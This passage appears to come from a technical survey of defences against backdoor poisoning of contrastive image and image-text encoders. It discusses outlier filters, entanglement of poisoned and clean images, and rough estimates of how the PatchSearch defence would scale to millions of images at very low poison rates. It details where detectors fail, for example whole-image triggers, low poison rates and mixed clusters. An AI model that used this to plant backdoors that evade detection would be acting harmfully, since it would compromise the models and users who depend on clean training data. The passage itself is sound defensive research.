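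Tests at higher poison rates support this explanation. SLOF's AUC for the patch stayed above 99.8% at rates up to 5%, then dropped to 63% at 10%. Raising $k$ from 16 to 256 brought it back to almost 100%. At a 10% rate, a batch contains about 205 poisoned images, so the 256th neighbour has to be clean. By the same reasoning, however, $k = 16$ should start to fail at a rate of about 0.8%, when a batch contains 16 poisoned images. It still worked at 5%, so the poisoned images must have stood out in some other way too.

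Both filters should catch a rare, conspicuous patch whose images form a tight group far from everything else. With a whole-image trigger, the images can still be isolated, but there is no patch to cut out and move. In the pasted-patch attack on ImageNet-100, there is a patch to move, but the images may not be isolated. A batch of 2,048 images would contain about ten patched Rottweilers, ten ordinary ones, and about 20 images of every other class. If the two kinds of Rottweiler lie close together, a patched one has as many near neighbours as any other image and may not look like an outlier. This is a guess, because Huang and colleagues tested their method only on CLIP.

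Their results for matching captions also support this. That attack is the closest counterpart to pasting a patch on real Rottweilers, and it was the hardest to detect with both ResNet-50 and ViT-B. A patched picture of a banana is presumably closer to clean pictures of bananas than a patched picture of a street is.

Li, Pang and colleagues (2023), in *On the Difficulty of Defending Contrastive Learning against Backdoor Attacks*, measured how far poisoned and clean images mix in image-only training, an effect they call entanglement. For each clean image of the target class, they found the nearest neighbours in a sample containing equal numbers of poisoned images and images from each class, then counted how many neighbours were poisoned. In contrastive encoders, poisoned images were much more common among the neighbours than images of an unrelated class, whereas in supervised networks they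 were no more common. For MoCo on CIFAR-100, poisoned images made up about 31% of the neighbours, roughly the same share as images of the target class.

Their explanation is that a supervised network only has to predict the label, so it can learn the trigger from the poisoned images and ignore the rest of the picture. A contrastive encoder has no label linking the trigger to the target. It links them only if it also detects the target's ordinary features in the poisoned images, which keeps those images close to clean ones.

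Li and colleagues tested three training-set filters, mostly with whole-image frequency triggers on CIFAR-10, and all three failed because of entanglement. When ABL flagged 1% of the images, it caught 92.8% of the poisoned images with a supervised network but 2.4% with a contrastive one. Activation Clustering and SCAn did badly, as they had in the earlier CTRL tests, although SCAn found 77% of images with a patch trigger when it was allowed to flag 2% of the clean images. Li and colleagues also tried several defences that inspect or repair a trained model or check its inputs, but their comparison does not include PatchSearch.

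This is only weak evidence against PatchSearch, which can work with mixed clusters.

Li and colleagues also proposed their own filter, which does the opposite of DAO and deletes the densest clusters. It relies on the same tight grouping of poisoned images but measures it across the whole training set, where those images have each other as neighbours. On CIFAR-10 with 1% poison, one setting caught 96.6% of the poisoned images and deleted 10.2% of the clean ones, and attack success after retraining was 13.3%. A stricter setting deleted only 0.4% of the clean images but missed about 100 poisoned ones, and the attack still succeeded 43.8% of the time. A slower clustering algorithm caught 99.6% of the poisoned images and flagged no clean ones, but it took 1.5 hours on 50,000 small images, compared with about ten seconds for the faster one.

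Results on CIFAR-10 may not carry over to larger images and more classes. When Chen and colleagues tested SCAn against Noisy Alignment, SCAn identified the poisoned class on CIFAR-10 but failed completely on ImageNet-100.

### Patch search at three million images

Researchers have run PatchSearch on a few datasets besides ImageNet-100. Tejankar and colleagues used CIFAR-10 and added photographs from Food101 to ImageNet-100, Qian and colleagues used STL-10, and the DEFUSE tests included attacks on image–text encoders. The poison rate in these tests was about 0.5% or more, at least 50 times the rate that Carlini and Terzis used for their main attack. Gupta and Passerone describe PatchSearch as "modular for large-scale filtering" in a table of defences, but this is a judgement about its design, not a test result. Newer filters also lack tests at low poison rates. For example, *SCR*, a detector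 of poisoned samples published in November 2026, typically uses rates of 1% or 5% in its main comparison.

A rough calculation, not based on any published run, shows what lower rates would do to the search. Suppose that 75 of 3 million images are poisoned and all 75 fall into one of 1,000 equal clusters. Each cluster holds 3,000 images, so only 2.5% of that cluster is poisoned. Two random picks from it include a poisoned image with probability

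$$1 - (1 - 0.025)^2 \approx 0.05$$

The search draws again in later rounds, but after each miss the cluster has perhaps a one-in-four chance of being dropped. Overall, the chance of ever scoring a poisoned image is about 17%. Even scoring one would not help much. PatchSearch scores about 50 images from the clusters it keeps longest, and at a rate of 2.5% only one or two of them would be poisoned. The other 18 or 19 of the 20 patches used to train the poison classifier would be harmless, so the classifier would learn to delete ordinary pictures.

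With 300 poisoned images in one cluster, two picks would include a poisoned image 19% of the time. The search would score about five in total, which is better but still well short of 20.

More clusters would help, as they did in the ambulance tests on ImageNet-100. To keep clusters at the ImageNet-100 average of 127 images, a developer would need

$$\frac{3{,}000{,}000}{127} \approx 24{,}000$$

centres. If all 75 poisoned images shared one of these small clusters, they would make up 59% of it, and two picks would hit one 83% of the time. With the other settings unchanged, PatchSearch would score about 190,000 images. At the speed that Tejankar and colleagues measured, this would take about 36 hours on four graphics cards instead of an hour and a half. A cheaper option is to keep 1,000 clusters and score 70 images from each in a single round, which gives the same 83% chance in about 13 hours.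 But this would yield only about two poisoned images, so the developer would then have to search the highest-scoring clusters thoroughly.

These estimates assume that the patch test still works, which is doubtful at the lowest rate. The backdoor from 75 images is weak, and a weak backdoor already made the search fail with MoCo v2. The backdoor is also much less effective when the patch is outside its usual corner, so pasting a candidate elsewhere on the flip test images would understate the candidate's effect. A 16-pixel patch fills only 7% of a 60-pixel window, so the developer would also have to find a much smaller window size.

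Outlier scores could make the search easier. At a 0.01% poison rate, the 1% of pairs with the highest DAO scores should contain more than 95% of the images with the patch. In Huang and colleagues' dataset, that subset would have 23,000 images, about 220 of them poisoned. Its poison rate would be roughly 1%, as high as the rates in the ImageNet-100 tests. PatchSearch could score the subset in a little over four hours and might show the developer the patch, which an outlier score cannot do. The combination would be worth testing, but it would have the weaknesses of both methods and would miss any poisoned image that does not look like an outlier.
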